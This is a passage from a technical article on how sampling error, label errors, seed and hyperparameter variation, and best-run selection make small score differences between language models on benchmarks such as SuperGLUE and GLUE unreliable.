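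How much pairing helps depends on how alike the models are. Sida Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of modern language models and found that on many tests the paired error of a difference is about as large as the error of one score, so pairing reduces the error of the difference by a factor of about 1.4. Averaging over several answers to each question can reduce it further, because these models' answers vary. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points to be told apart in an unpaired comparison, 8 in a paired one, and 2 to 4 with averaging as well. Repeating the questions doesn't help with a fine-tuned classifier, which normally gives the same answer each time.

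By his rule of thumb, the difference between two SuperGLUE suite averages has a standard error of about 1.0 point. If the two models disagreed on only 10% of the questions in each task, the standard error would be about 0.8 points. Either way, a half-point gap is almost no evidence of which model would do better on new questions.

A significant result also applies only to the two trained models, and Card and colleagues limit their analysis to that comparison. It doesn't establish that A's training recipe is better than B's, since a second run of the same recipe could give a different result.

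### How large a difference a test set can detect

A significance test may fail to find a difference between two models because the test set is too small. Statistical power is the probability that the test will find a real difference, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Card and colleagues estimate power by simulation. They assume a true gap between two models and a rate at which the models agree, generate thousands of artificial test sets with those properties, run McNemar's test on each, and count how often it finds a significant difference in the right direction.

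In one example, a new model is 2 percentage points more accurate than the old one and agrees with it on 90% of questions. With 500 test questions, the statistical power is about 25%, so about three out of four such experiments would miss the real improvement. With 2,000 questions, the power is nearly 80%.

Low power also makes significant results overstate the true gap between models. In the 500-question example, the 2-point gap reaches significance only when the sample happens to exaggerate it, so the average significant result shows a gap of about 4 points, 1.9 times the true one. The smaller the test set, the more likely a significant result is to favor the worse model. If researchers mainly publish significant gains, the published gains will be too large.

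Card and colleagues then applied the method to GLUE. They collected 119 accuracy comparisons from 14 papers and estimated the smallest gain over the best system of May 2020 that each task could detect with 80% power. For WNLI, the GLUE counterpart of WSC, which has about 147 test questions, the smallest detectable gain was 5.3 points, while the gains that papers claimed averaged 1.7. For MRPC and SST-2, with about 1,800 questions each, the smallest detectable gains were 1.6 and 1.0 points, and the claimed gains averaged 0.6 on both. The larger tasks had better power. Overall, they estimated that only 46% of the reported improvements had adequate power and that about half would have been significant. Most of the papers had not tested significance, so these estimates are predictions from a regression on the models' typical agreement.

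Their estimate of 1.2 points for RTE applies to the test set of 3,000 questions. Error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so the estimate for the 277 dev questions is about 4 points if the agreement is similar. Shazeer's eight versions span 3.6 points on RTE.

Miller gives a formula that needs no simulation:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² ω² / δ²

Here δ is the gap to detect and ω² is the variance of the difference per question. The two constants correspond to a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. If ω² = 1/9, which for right-or-wrong answers means that one model is right and the other wrong on about 11% of questions, detecting a gap of 3 points takes 969 questions. He concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. In SuperGLUE, only BoolQ and ReCoRD have that many, and MultiRC comes close if we ignore its clusters. Solved for δ, the formula gives a detectable gap of 1.6 points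 on BoolQ, 3.7 on WiC and 9.3 on COPA. For the suite average, the two error estimates above give a detectable gap of about 2.3 to 2.8 points, more than the entire range of scores in Shazeer's experiment.

Researchers have been slow to adopt suitable statistical methods. According to *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model evaluations, the methods are decades old but researchers had no standard tool for applying them to this task. The library takes a table of results on individual questions, because a paired test needs more than two overall scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's (2026) finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

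### When the normal approximation fails

The factor of 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which the distribution of the accuracy approaches as n grows, by the central limit theorem (CLT). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that researchers rely on this approximation for test sets that are too small. They simulated 80,000 test results with known true accuracies, on sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and checked how often a method's interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained it 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and the intervals did worse on smaller sets.

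The normal approximation fails at a perfect score. SuperGLUE's human baseline is 100% on both COPA and WSC, from 100 questions each, so the formula gives a standard error of zero. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend, gives a range from 96.3% to 100%. For the model with 50 of 56 CB answers right, the Wilson interval is 78.5% to 95.0%, compared with 81.2% to 97.4% from the normal approximation.

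They also tested paired comparisons and F1 scores, the cases that matter most for SuperGLUE. In the paired simulations, every method except the Bayesian ones gave intervals that were too narrow on small sets. The bootstrap, a popular method that repeatedly redraws questions from the existing set, also gave intervals that were too narrow for F1. Miller had called the bootstrap mostly unnecessary when a test has many questions, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. For accuracy on sets of 56 to 104 questions, the correction moves the ends of an interval by two or three points. It is worth making, but it is small compared with an interval 16 points wide, and no method can remove the uncertainty that comes from having so few questions.

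### Wrong and ambiguous labels

All these calculations assume the answer key is right, but Declerck and colleagues found errors in several SuperGLUE tasks. A BoolQ passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the answer marked correct is that washing your hair with it is bad. In MultiRC, "Mass of the object" is marked true and "The object's mass" false for the same question. A WiC item uses "criticism" in two sentences about politicians under attack, and the two uses are labeled as different senses.

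In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) counted errors in samples from fifteen benchmarks. They gave each question to several strong models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. In 200 questions from the original Winograd set, one of the sources of WSC's dev questions, they found five bad questions and no wrong labels. In each of three reading-comprehension sets, they found between 41 and 86 bad questions out of 250. These are minimum figures, since the method misses a bad question if every model agrees with the key.

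In a paired comparison, a wrong label affects the gap between two models only when their answers differ. It then gives the point to the wrong model, so correcting it moves the gap by two questions. In the 100-question example, correcting one label among the eight questions credited only to A changes the split from 8–2 to 7–3. A's lead drops from 6 points to 4, and χ² drops from 3.6 to 1.6.

Correcting the answer key can also favour one kind of model. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) studies a task close to WiC, choosing the sense in which a text uses a word. It scores one fixed set of predictions against successively better answer keys. The last round of corrections raised the scores of the large language models by 1.7 to 3.8 points and those of systems trained specifically for the task by only 0.3 to 0.7, so the gap between the two kinds of system changed by at least a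 point.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels in ten popular test sets were wrong, but found that correcting or removing them did not change the models' relative rankings. At that rate, CB would have about two wrong labels, COPA and WSC about three each, and BoolQ about 108. CB may have fewer, because SuperGLUE includes only the CB examples on which more than 80% of annotators agreed.

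For eight nearly identical models, label errors are probably a smaller problem than sampling error. If two models disagree on 10% of COPA's questions and the three wrong labels fall at random, the chance that at least one affects a question they disagree on is about 27%. The real figure is probably higher, since models tend to disagree on ambiguous questions.

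## Variation between training runs and tuning choices

Sampling error comes from the choice of questions used to test one finished model. Repeating the same training recipe with different seeds produces a different model. Besides the pretraining seed, there is a fine-tuning seed, which sets the initial weights of the task layer, a small classifier, and the order of the labelled examples. Researchers also choose hyperparameters, the settings that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights. They also choose which checkpoint's score to report.

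If each source shifts the score by an amount that doesn't depend on the others, the variances add up:

Var(score) = σ²(pretraining seed) + σ²(task layer) + σ²(data order) + σ²(hyperparameters) + σ²(checkpoint) + σ²(sampling)

The data-order term, for example, is the variance of the average scores for each data order. The largest term dominates because the terms are squared standard deviations. Three sources with standard deviations of 4, 1 and 1 points give a total standard deviation of √18 ≈ 4.2 points, and removing both small sources only lowers it to 4.

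The sum is only approximate when the effect of one source depends on another, and an exact sum then needs an extra term for each combination of sources. For example, in the image classifiers studied in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026), changing the scale of the initial weights moved test accuracy by 26.5 points under plain gradient descent but by only 4.3 points under Adam, a more elaborate training algorithm.

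### BERT fine-tuned 2,100 times

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, separated two sources of randomness in fine-tuning by giving the initial weights of the task layer (2,048 numbers) and the order of the data their own seeds. Nothing else varied between runs, which all used the same hyperparameters and started from the same pretrained BERT with 340 million parameters. The four tasks, all from GLUE, were RTE, MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same thing), CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) and SST (whether a film review is positive). On each of the first three, they ran every combination of 25 sets of initial weights and 25 data orders, for 625 runs per task. On SST they used 15 of each, for 225 runs.

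| | MRPC | RTE | CoLA | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 3,700 | 2,500 | 8,600 | 67,000 |
| Dev questions | 409 | 277 | 1,043 | 873 |
| Standard deviation, all runs (points) | 6.1 | 6.9 | 10.1 | 0.28 |
| Same initial weights, different orders | 5.8 | 6.6 | 9.0 | 0.28 |
| Same order, different initial weights | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.5 | 0.24 |

Dodge and colleagues concluded that the initial weights and the data order contribute about equally, but fixing either one removes very little of the spread. On RTE the total variance is 6.9² = 47.6. Fixing the initial weights reduces it to 43.6, a drop of about 8%, and fixing the data order reduces it by about 6%. The remaining 86% or so comes from the particular combination of weights and order, plus any randomness that the two seeds don't control. A researcher who varied only one seed would therefore still see nearly all of the noise, but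 adding up the two separate effects would miss most of it.

On MRPC, RTE and CoLA, some runs diverged and scored about as well as always giving the most common answer, which gets 53% on RTE. The scores therefore form two clusters, and whether a run lands in the lower one depends on the combination of its initial weights and data order.

Dodge and colleagues also reported that some seeds are better than others. For initial weights and for data order on each task, they compared the seeds with the best and worst averages, and found all eight differences significant at the 5% level. This test is too lenient, because the best and worst of 25 averages lie about 3.9 standard errors apart even if all the seeds are equally good, which typically gives a p-value near 0.008. Five of their eight p-values are between 0.003 and 0.033, so chance could explain those differences. The other three p-values (initial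 weights on MRPC and RTE, data order on SST) are much smaller, and those seeds probably did differ.

*On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2021) traces the failed runs to vanishing gradients, meaning that the corrections training applies to the weights shrink to almost nothing and the model stops learning. The paper rejects researchers' earlier explanations that the instability came from small datasets or from fine-tuning erasing what the model had learned in pretraining. Better training settings prevented most of these failures, but models that fitted the training data equally well still had noticeably different test scores.

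### Five seeds on thirteen tasks

Fine-tuning can still fail this way. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT of about the same size, with five seeds on each of 13 GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks. They set the learning rate and the number of passes through the data separately for each task to try to reproduce published scores. The run-to-run standard deviation of accuracy was 18.2 points on SuperGLUE's RTE task, 12.8 on its COPA task and 0.07 on QQP, a GLUE task about recognising duplicate questions. The paper calls these figures variances, but its formula gives the standard deviation.

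Zhou and colleagues trained on the GLUE version of RTE with a learning rate of 0.00001 and got a mean accuracy of 84.0 with a standard deviation of 0.47. On the SuperGLUE version, they used a learning rate of 0.00002 and got a mean of 69.6 with a standard deviation of 18.2. The paper lists different dev-set sizes for the two setups, so they may differ in other ways, but the learning rate is the most likely cause of the difference in results. If so, a hyperparameter can change both the mean score and how much scores vary.

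The paper's other statistics suggest that the noise came from a few runs that did much worse than the others. On MultiRC, the mean recall was 68.2 with a standard deviation of 38.2. One run that never marked an answer as true and four runs with a recall of about 85 would produce these figures. The MultiRC accuracy figures are also consistent with this, with one run at about 57% and the others at about 84%. On SuperGLUE's RTE, the figures are consistent with three runs at about 83% and two at about 50%, which is chance level.

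Zhou and colleagues suggest that the stability of QQP comes from its large training set or from the simplicity of the task. But QQP also has by far the largest dev set, and a large dev set makes scores look stable regardless of the training. Suppose two runs are equally good but give different answers on a share d of n yes/no questions. By the paired formula, the difference between their scores has variance d/n. Each run contributes half of that, so a single run has a standard deviation of

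σ = √(d / 2n)

The paper reports how often pairs of runs agreed, so we can compare this prediction with the measured spread on the ten binary tasks scored by accuracy.

| Task | Training examples | Dev questions | Agreement between runs (%) | Predicted σ (points) | Measured σ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 363,846 | 40,430 | 96.0 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| QNLI | 104,743 | 5,463 | 96.8 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
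| BoolQ | 9,427 | 3,270 | 94.8 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| SST-2 | 67,349 | 872 | 98.1 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| MRPC | 3,668 | 408 | 92.2 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| RTE (GLUE) | 2,490 | 277 | 92.8 | 1.1 | 0.47 |
| WiC | 5,428 | 638 | 79.1 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| MultiRC | 27,243 | 4,848 | 76.2 | 0.50 | 12.2 |
| COPA | 400 | 100 | 67.6 | 4.0 | 12.8 |
| RTE (SuperGLUE) | 2,490 | 277 | 71.8 | 2.3 | 18.2 |

The SuperGLUE dev set sizes come from the public files. The paper lists different sizes for some of these tasks, which would change the predictions by about a third at most.

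In the first six rows, the predicted spread is within a factor of about 2.5 of the measured spread, which is as close as five runs allow. The runs on these tasks were about equally good, and their scores differed because they got different questions right. In the last three rows, the measured spread is far larger than predicted, so the runs differed in quality.

If QQP had only 277 dev questions and its runs still disagreed on 4% of them, its standard deviation would be 0.85 points instead of 0.07. QQP therefore looks stable mostly because its dev set is large. A larger training set may also make runs agree more often, but how much is unclear from these data, because tasks with more training examples tend to have more dev questions too. Zhou and colleagues found only a weak correlation, −0.25, between training-set size and spread. A cleaner experiment would be to fine-tune on small subsets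 of QQP and score every run on the full dev set.

Scores for current models also vary between training runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek. After weeks of comparing training recipes, they trained one configuration three times with different seeds and got 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a test of 1,000 questions. The 7.7-point range was larger than any recipe effect they had measured. They estimated the run-to-run standard deviation at 4.4 points, though an estimate from three runs could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Most of the low run's shortfall came from logic questions, where it scored 35.6 against 56.2 and 54.0 for the others.

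Kirouane and Petrocheilos had the models always choose the most probable next token, which removes another source of noise. Many evaluations instead draw each token at random according to its probability, so the same trained model can score differently each time it is tested. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) repeated such tests with 20 seeds for each of nine models. The standard deviations ranged from 5 to 15 points and were largest on two competition-maths sets, where each question is worth 2.5 to 3.3 points.

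### Pretraining seeds

Few teams repeat pretraining because it takes far more computation than fine-tuning. For *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues pretrained the smaller version of BERT 25 times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each model five times on the GLUE tasks. Each pretraining run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's AI chips.

One way to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning is to compare the answers of pairs of fine-tuned models. Two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy gave the same answer to 74.3% of RTE questions, compared with 73.0% for two models fine-tuned from copies pretrained with different seeds. About 95% of the disagreement appears even when the pretraining seed is the same. On MNLI, a much larger task of the same kind, agreement was 93.6% within one copy and 90.1% between copies, so fine-tuning accounts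 for only about two thirds of the disagreement. The pretraining seed accounts for a larger share of the disagreement when fine-tuning is more stable.

The pretraining seed matters most on questions unlike those in the training data. Sellam and colleagues also tested the MNLI models on HANS, where the shortcuts that models learn from MNLI give wrong answers. On the hardest part of HANS, accuracy varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds.

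This noise can hide the effects of large changes to pretraining. Sellam and colleagues compared five models after one million and two million pretraining steps. Doubling the pretraining clearly raised accuracy on MNLI, by 0.7 points (p < 0.001). Accuracy on RTE rose more, by 1.1 points, but that gain could easily have come from chance (p = 0.14). Accuracy on MRPC did not improve.

To compute these probabilities, they repeatedly redrew both the seeds and the test items at random and counted how often the difference disappeared. Leaving out either source of variation makes a result look too certain. In a comparison of two ways to reduce gender bias, the p-value was 0.005 when they redrew only the seeds, 0.053 when they redrew only the test items, and 0.13 when they redrew both.

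Without fine-tuning, scores depend less on the seed. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial weights, and tested them without fine-tuning. The standard deviation between runs, averaged over 21 checkpoints, was 2.15 points on COPA, which has 100 questions, and 0.21 on HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 questions asking for the most sensible continuation of a text. The formula σ = √(d / 2n) gives both figures if the models are equally good and, for any two of them, exactly one is right on about 9% of questions. The size of the tests is therefore enough to explain the tenfold difference in noise.

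van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied decoders at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten pretraining seeds each, also without fine-tuning. Accuracy was largely consistent across seeds. Individual answers were much less so: two seeds of the same size reached only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Two of the 50 runs, both at 410 million parameters, scored far below the others of their size. The loss had spiked in both runs, and in no others, so a researcher watching the loss would have noticed the problem before running any tasks.

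These studies suggest that most of the run-to-run noise on small SuperGLUE tasks comes from fine-tuning. This noise is relatively easy to measure because fine-tuning takes less compute to repeat than pretraining. But repeating only fine-tuning can't show how much a new pretraining seed would change the result, which also matters for claims about a pretraining recipe.

### Hyperparameters

A comparison between two models also depends on whether the hyperparameters suit both of them. Narang and colleagues used the same hyperparameters for nearly every change to the Transformer they tested, and switched to a different training algorithm only for designs that had trained badly. To see what tuning could achieve, they chose one weak design, the Universal Transformer, which applies a single layer repeatedly instead of stacking different layers. Its validation loss after 65,536 steps was 2.40, compared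 with 2.182 for the baseline.

They then tried 25 configurations, varying the number of repetitions, model size, learning-rate schedule and other settings. Only two improved on the starting point. The best, which cut the repetitions from 16 to 2 and made the model slightly larger, reached a loss of 2.265, still 0.083 above the baseline.

The gain of 0.135 nats is almost four times the original configuration's run-to-run standard deviation of 0.036, so it is probably mostly real. It is also nearly three times the gap between the best and worst of Shazeer's eight versions at the end of pretraining. Tuning can therefore change both the loss and the task scores by more than the differences researchers want to measure.

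Narang and colleagues argue that a truly useful improvement should work without special tuning, and that if the settings had been the main obstacle, they would have happened to suit a few of the many designs tried, but they suited very few. This is a reasonable standard for deciding what to adopt, but the settings came from T5, whose architecture is almost the same as the baseline's, so they favour designs close to it. Shazeer's versions differ from the baseline in only one component and probably suffer little from this, though a very different design might suffer more.

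The same problem is worse in fine-tuning. The two RTE results for RoBERTa suggest that a learning rate that works for one pretrained model can make another diverge. The resulting gap in SuperGLUE scores would look like a difference in model quality.

### Reporting the best run

The remaining choice is which result to report. Suppose a run is equally likely to score 70 or 74, so its expected score is 72. A team that trains two models with the same recipe and reports the better score will report 74 unless both runs score 70, which happens a quarter of the time. The expected reported score is therefore 73. With three runs it rises to 73.5, although the recipe has not improved.

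For scores that follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of k runs is

E[best of k] = μ + c_k σ, where c_k = ∫ z · k φ(z) Φ(z)^(k−1) dz

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(z) is the probability of a value below z. The formula integrates over every possible best score z. Any of the k runs can be the one that scores z, and the other k − 1 must all score lower. The table gives c_k and the resulting inflation for two of T5's standard deviations, 0.42 for the suite average and 2.74 for COPA.

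| Runs | c_k | Inflation of the suite average (points) | Inflation of COPA (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| 25 | 1.97 | 0.8 | 5.4 |

Results in the paper by Zhou and colleagues can be used to test this formula. For each task, the paper reports an average over five seeds and a single score, listed with one of those seeds, as its replication of the published result. On the seven GLUE tasks, the single scores are 0.9 to 1.6 standard deviations above the averages, with a mean of 1.2. The formula gives 1.16 for the best of five.

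The best of many runs of one model can outscore a better model. Dodge and colleagues' best BERT run reached 77.3 on RTE, while earlier papers had reported 70.0 and 70.4 for the same model. On MRPC, their best run scored 91.4, higher than the published scores of three newer models, XLNet (89.2), RoBERTa (90.9) and ALBERT (90.9). BERT itself was unchanged, but it had 625 runs, and the newer models presumably had far fewer. The formula for normally distributed scores would overstate this effect, because the failed runs widen the spread without raising the top scores.

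Part of the gain from choosing the best run may come from a better model. If true accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, and luck with the dev questions adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, the total standard deviation is √(1 + 4) = 2.24. The best of ten runs would then score, on average, 1.54 × 2.24 = 3.4 points above the mean. Only a fifth of the variance comes from true differences, so on new questions the chosen model would be about 0.7 points better than average, and the other 2.7 points would disappear. Choosing a run on the dev set and then scoring it once on the test set removes the 2.7 points. The 0.7 points remain, but they reflect that run rather than the training recipe.

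Choosing the best checkpoint also inflates the score within a single run. Narang and colleagues fine-tuned for 262,144 steps, saved a checkpoint every 2,500, and used the same validation data both to choose the best of about 104 checkpoints and to report its score. Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so the inflation is smaller than it would be for 104 separate runs, but calculating it requires knowing how similar they are. The gap of 1.4 to 2.1 points between Shazeer's task scores and his suite averages gives a rough idea of its size, since that gap probably comes from choosing a checkpoint for each task.

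If two models have equally noisy scores and the same number of runs and checkpoints, the inflation is the same for both on average and cancels out when they are compared. But if a team compares the best of its own ten runs with a single published score, its recipe will appear better by 1.54 standard deviations on average even if the two recipes are identical. The comparison is also biased when the numbers of runs are equal but one model's scores are noisier, because that model gains more from each extra attempt.

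## Why rankings change from task to task

Two models can swap ranks from one task to the next even if they are equally good, because each task score has its own noise. They can also swap ranks because they have different strengths, such as resolving pronouns or answering questions about a passage. These two causes are hard to tell apart from a single table of scores.

### Re-ranking 55 models

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, argue that a method's reputation depends partly on which tasks researchers happen to have adopted as standard. To test this on SuperGLUE, they took the task scores of 55 models from Narang and colleagues' experiments, which retested published changes to the Transformer. They then ranked the models by average score on each of the 255 possible combinations of the eight tasks, from single tasks to the full suite.

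Six different models ranked first on at least one of the eight tasks. Across the 70 possible sets of four of these tasks, six different models ranked first, and there were almost 60 different top-three rankings.

They also compared each task's ranking with the ranking by full score, using Kendall's τ. With C the number of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order, and D the number they put in opposite orders,

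τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The average over the eight tasks was 0.648. On a typical task, therefore, about 82% of the 1,485 pairs formed by the 55 models were in the same order as on the full score, and the other 18%, about 260 pairs, were in the opposite order.

Part of this agreement with the full score is automatic, since each task makes up an eighth of it. If the task scores were all unrelated noise with the same spread, each would still have a correlation of 1/√8 = 0.35 with the average, which for normally distributed scores gives a τ of about 0.23. The observed τ of 0.648 is far higher, so the tasks do agree substantially. These models also differ much more than Shazeer's eight versions do, with SuperGLUE averages from 54 to 77 across the 52 models in Narang and colleagues' main table.

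For a closer look, Dehghani and colleagues picked ten of the models and listed the top five for various combinations of tasks:

| Tasks | Top five, in order |
|---|---|
| All eight | Switch, mixture of experts, adaptive softmax, baseline, Universal |
| WSC | Universal, Switch, adaptive softmax, Weighted, baseline |
| WiC | Mixture of experts, Switch, baseline, Funnel, Universal |
| BoolQ, CB | Adaptive softmax, baseline, mixture of experts, Switch, Weighted |
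| MultiRC, WSC | Switch, Universal, adaptive softmax, mixture of experts, Weighted |
| CB, ReCoRD, WSC | Adaptive softmax, Switch, mixture of experts, baseline, Weighted |
| RTE, WiC, WSC | Switch, mixture of experts, adaptive softmax, Universal, baseline |

Switch and mixture of experts replace each feed-forward network with a set of networks, and each token uses only a few of them. Adaptive softmax saves computation when predicting rare words. The Weighted Transformer splits attention into branches with learned weights, and the Funnel Transformer shortens its representation of the text from one group of layers to the next.

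The Universal Transformer ranks first on WSC, although its validation loss of 2.053 is the worst of the ten models. Only five of the 52 models in the main table have a higher loss.

### One score for each model and task

Dehghani and colleagues present the changes of rank as an effect of task selection. That is correct as a description, since the ranking does change when the tasks change. But it leaves open why it changes. A simple model of the scores helps here. Write the score of model m on task t as

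score(m, t) = difficulty(t) + quality(m) + specialty(m, t) + noise(m, t)

Quality is how good a model is overall, and specialty is how much better or worse it does on a particular task than its quality would suggest. Users can learn something useful from a change in ranking if specialty is large, but if the noise is large, the change will probably disappear when somebody repeats the experiment.

With only one score per model and task, the data can't separate a model's specialty in a task from noise. Narang and colleagues seem to report scores of this kind. They ran the first eighth of pretraining five times to measure the spread of the loss, but they describe no repeated fine-tuning and give no spread for any SuperGLUE score. Each score is also the best of many checkpoints. Dehghani and colleagues themselves warn that a benchmark result is a single sample from the range of results a model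 could have produced.

### How many winners chance produces

Six winners on eight tasks sounds like a lot, but the number means little without knowing how many winners equally good models would produce. Suppose K models are equally good at everything, so that each has a chance of 1/K of coming first on any task. A given model fails to win a task with probability 1 − 1/K, and fails to win any of T tasks with probability (1 − 1/K)^T, if the tasks are independent. It therefore wins at least one with probability 1 − (1 − 1/K)^T. Adding this up over all K models gives the expected number of different winners:

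E[winners] = K(1 − (1 − 1/K)^T)

If each task's winner were picked at random, eight models would produce an average of 5.3 different winners across eight tasks. Shazeer's eight versions produced five, the most likely number under chance, with a probability of 42%. With 55 models the average would be 7.5, and Dehghani and colleagues found six different winners.

The same analysis also covered VTAB, comparing 32 models on its 19 image tasks, and Long Range Arena, which tests efficient versions of the Transformer on long inputs.

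| Comparison | Models | Tasks | Winners expected if all are equal | Winners observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shazeer's versions, SuperGLUE | 8 | 8 | 5.3 | 5 |
| Models of Narang and colleagues, SuperGLUE | 55 | 8 | 7.5 | 6 |
| Image models, VTAB | 32 | 19 | 14.5 | 12 |
| Efficient Transformers, Long Range Arena | 11 | 5 | 4.2 | 4 |

In every row, chance alone would produce at least as many winners as the researchers observed. The 55 models are clearly not equal, but a smaller group of equal models would also explain the figure, since twelve would produce 6.0 winners on average. The twelve best models in the main table of Narang and colleagues have SuperGLUE averages within 1.9 points of each other, while two rows for what appears to be the same baseline differ by 2.5 points.

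The count doesn't rule out specialties either, since eight models that were each truly the best at a different task would produce eight winners. But six winners are no evidence of specialties, because noise alone is enough to produce that many. The formula ignores ties, which are common on COPA and CB, and assumes that luck on one task is independent of luck on another. If models that get lucky on one task tend to get lucky on others, chance produces fewer winners.

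The almost 60 orderings of the top three models are also weak evidence. The 70 task combinations reuse the same eight scores for each model, and any two combinations share two tasks on average, so they are not 70 independent experiments. An ordering also counts as different if only the second and third models swap. In the main table, the full scores of the top three models are about 0.3 points apart from one model to the next, and almost any change of tasks can reverse a gap of that size.

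Giving each model a range of possible ranks shows when a first-place result could be due to chance. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) uses hypothesis tests between models to build confidence intervals for their ranks, though so far only within a single benchmark. On CB, no two of Shazeer's eight versions differ significantly, so each could rank anywhere from first to eighth.

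### Small tasks and large tasks

Shazeer's results also show how much SuperGLUE rankings depend on the choice of tasks. Bilinear has the highest average score on the four tasks with the largest dev sets (BoolQ, MultiRC, ReCoRD and WiC), and SwiGLU ranks fourth. On the other four (CB, COPA, RTE and WSC), SwiGLU ranks first and Bilinear fourth. The rank correlation between the two halves is 0.43.

The eight versions' scores span 1.3 points on the large tasks and 4.8 on the small ones. The small tasks therefore mostly determine which version has the highest equally weighted mean across the eight tasks, and that version is SwiGLU. Much of the wider span is noise, because the small tasks have the largest sampling error and, in most cases, the largest run-to-run standard deviations.

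### Does the flip come back?

Repeating the training with new seeds would separate specialty from noise. Specialty stays the same from run to run, while noise is new each time. So if R₁ and R₂ are what remains of a model's score on a task in two independent runs, after subtracting the task's difficulty and the model's quality, then

Var(R₁) = Var(specialty) + Var(noise)

Cov(R₁, R₂) = Var(specialty)

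If these remainders have a standard deviation of 3 points and a correlation of 0.2 between runs, specialty accounts for 20% of the variance (a standard deviation of 1.3 points) and noise for the other 80% (a standard deviation of 2.7 points).

A cruder check is to count how many models win the same task again. If eight models are equally good, each winner has a one in eight chance of winning its task again, so on average one of the eight winners repeats. Four or more would repeat only about 1% of the time. If the models really specialize in different tasks, most winners should repeat.

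The number of seeds needed to compare two models depends on the task. The T5 paper reports a run-to-run standard deviation of 2.03 points on WSC, so if two models each have one run, the gap between them has a standard deviation of 2.9 points. A 3-point lead could then easily be due to chance. With five runs each, the standard deviation of the gap between their averages would be 1.3 points, and the same lead would be fairly convincing.

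New seeds don't remove sampling error, though. A model might beat another on the same 104 WSC questions in every run because those questions suit it. Its lead would also have to hold on new questions to show that it is generally better at working out what pronouns refer to.

Nobody seems to have published such repeats for the 55 models, but Narang and colleagues trained most of them a second time in their learned-position experiment. The different way of tracking word order could suit some designs better than others, so this is not a clean repeat. They also reported only suite averages. The table lists both results for the ten models.

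| Model | Suite average, relative distances | Suite average, learned positions |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 75.38 | 72.21 |
| Mixture of experts | 74.55 | 68.82 |
| Adaptive softmax | 72.91 | 67.71 |
| Baseline | 71.66 | 69.72 |
| Universal | 70.13 | 60.54 |
| Weighted | 69.04 | not reported |
| Funnel | 67.34 | 67.11 |
| Lightweight convolution | 63.07 | 61.32 |
| Dynamic convolution | 58.30 | 55.16 |
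| Transparent attention | 54.31 | 53.77 |

The Universal Transformer was 1.5 points behind the baseline in the first experiment and 9.2 points behind in the second. Whatever put it in fifth place, and first on WSC, did not carry over to a slightly different setup. Its WSC win could still reflect a real strength that depends on how the model tracks word order, but luck is the simpler explanation.

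Transparent attention, which gives the decoder a weighted mixture of all the encoder's layers, is a better candidate for a real difference between tasks. Narang and colleagues also trained each design from scratch to translate English into German. Transparent attention scored 26.80 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, slightly above the baseline's 26.62. On SuperGLUE it was 17 points behind the baseline in the first experiment and 16 behind in the second. A deficit that large, found twice, can't be noise, so this design suits translation much better than it suits SuperGLUE.

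Tests of recent models also reveal specialties. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), researchers built 1,000-question test sets under four sampling schemes, each with a different mixture of subjects. They repeated the simulation 100 times, which shows how much of a change comes from the random choice of questions. Different mixtures still changed scores systematically and reversed the order of some pairs of models, even where the overall order of the leaderboard held.

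### Weak models stay weak

Three of the ten models never reached the top five in any combination of tasks that Dehghani and colleagues listed. These were the two that use convolutions in place of attention and the one with transparent attention. The Funnel and Weighted Transformers reached the top five only occasionally. Dehghani and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that a suite is fairly good at filtering out designs that do poorly on most tasks.

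Narang and colleagues' second experiment supports this conclusion. The rank correlation between their two experiments is 0.90 for the nine models scored in both. Switch came first both times, while dynamic convolution and transparent attention came last. Only the six models in between changed order.

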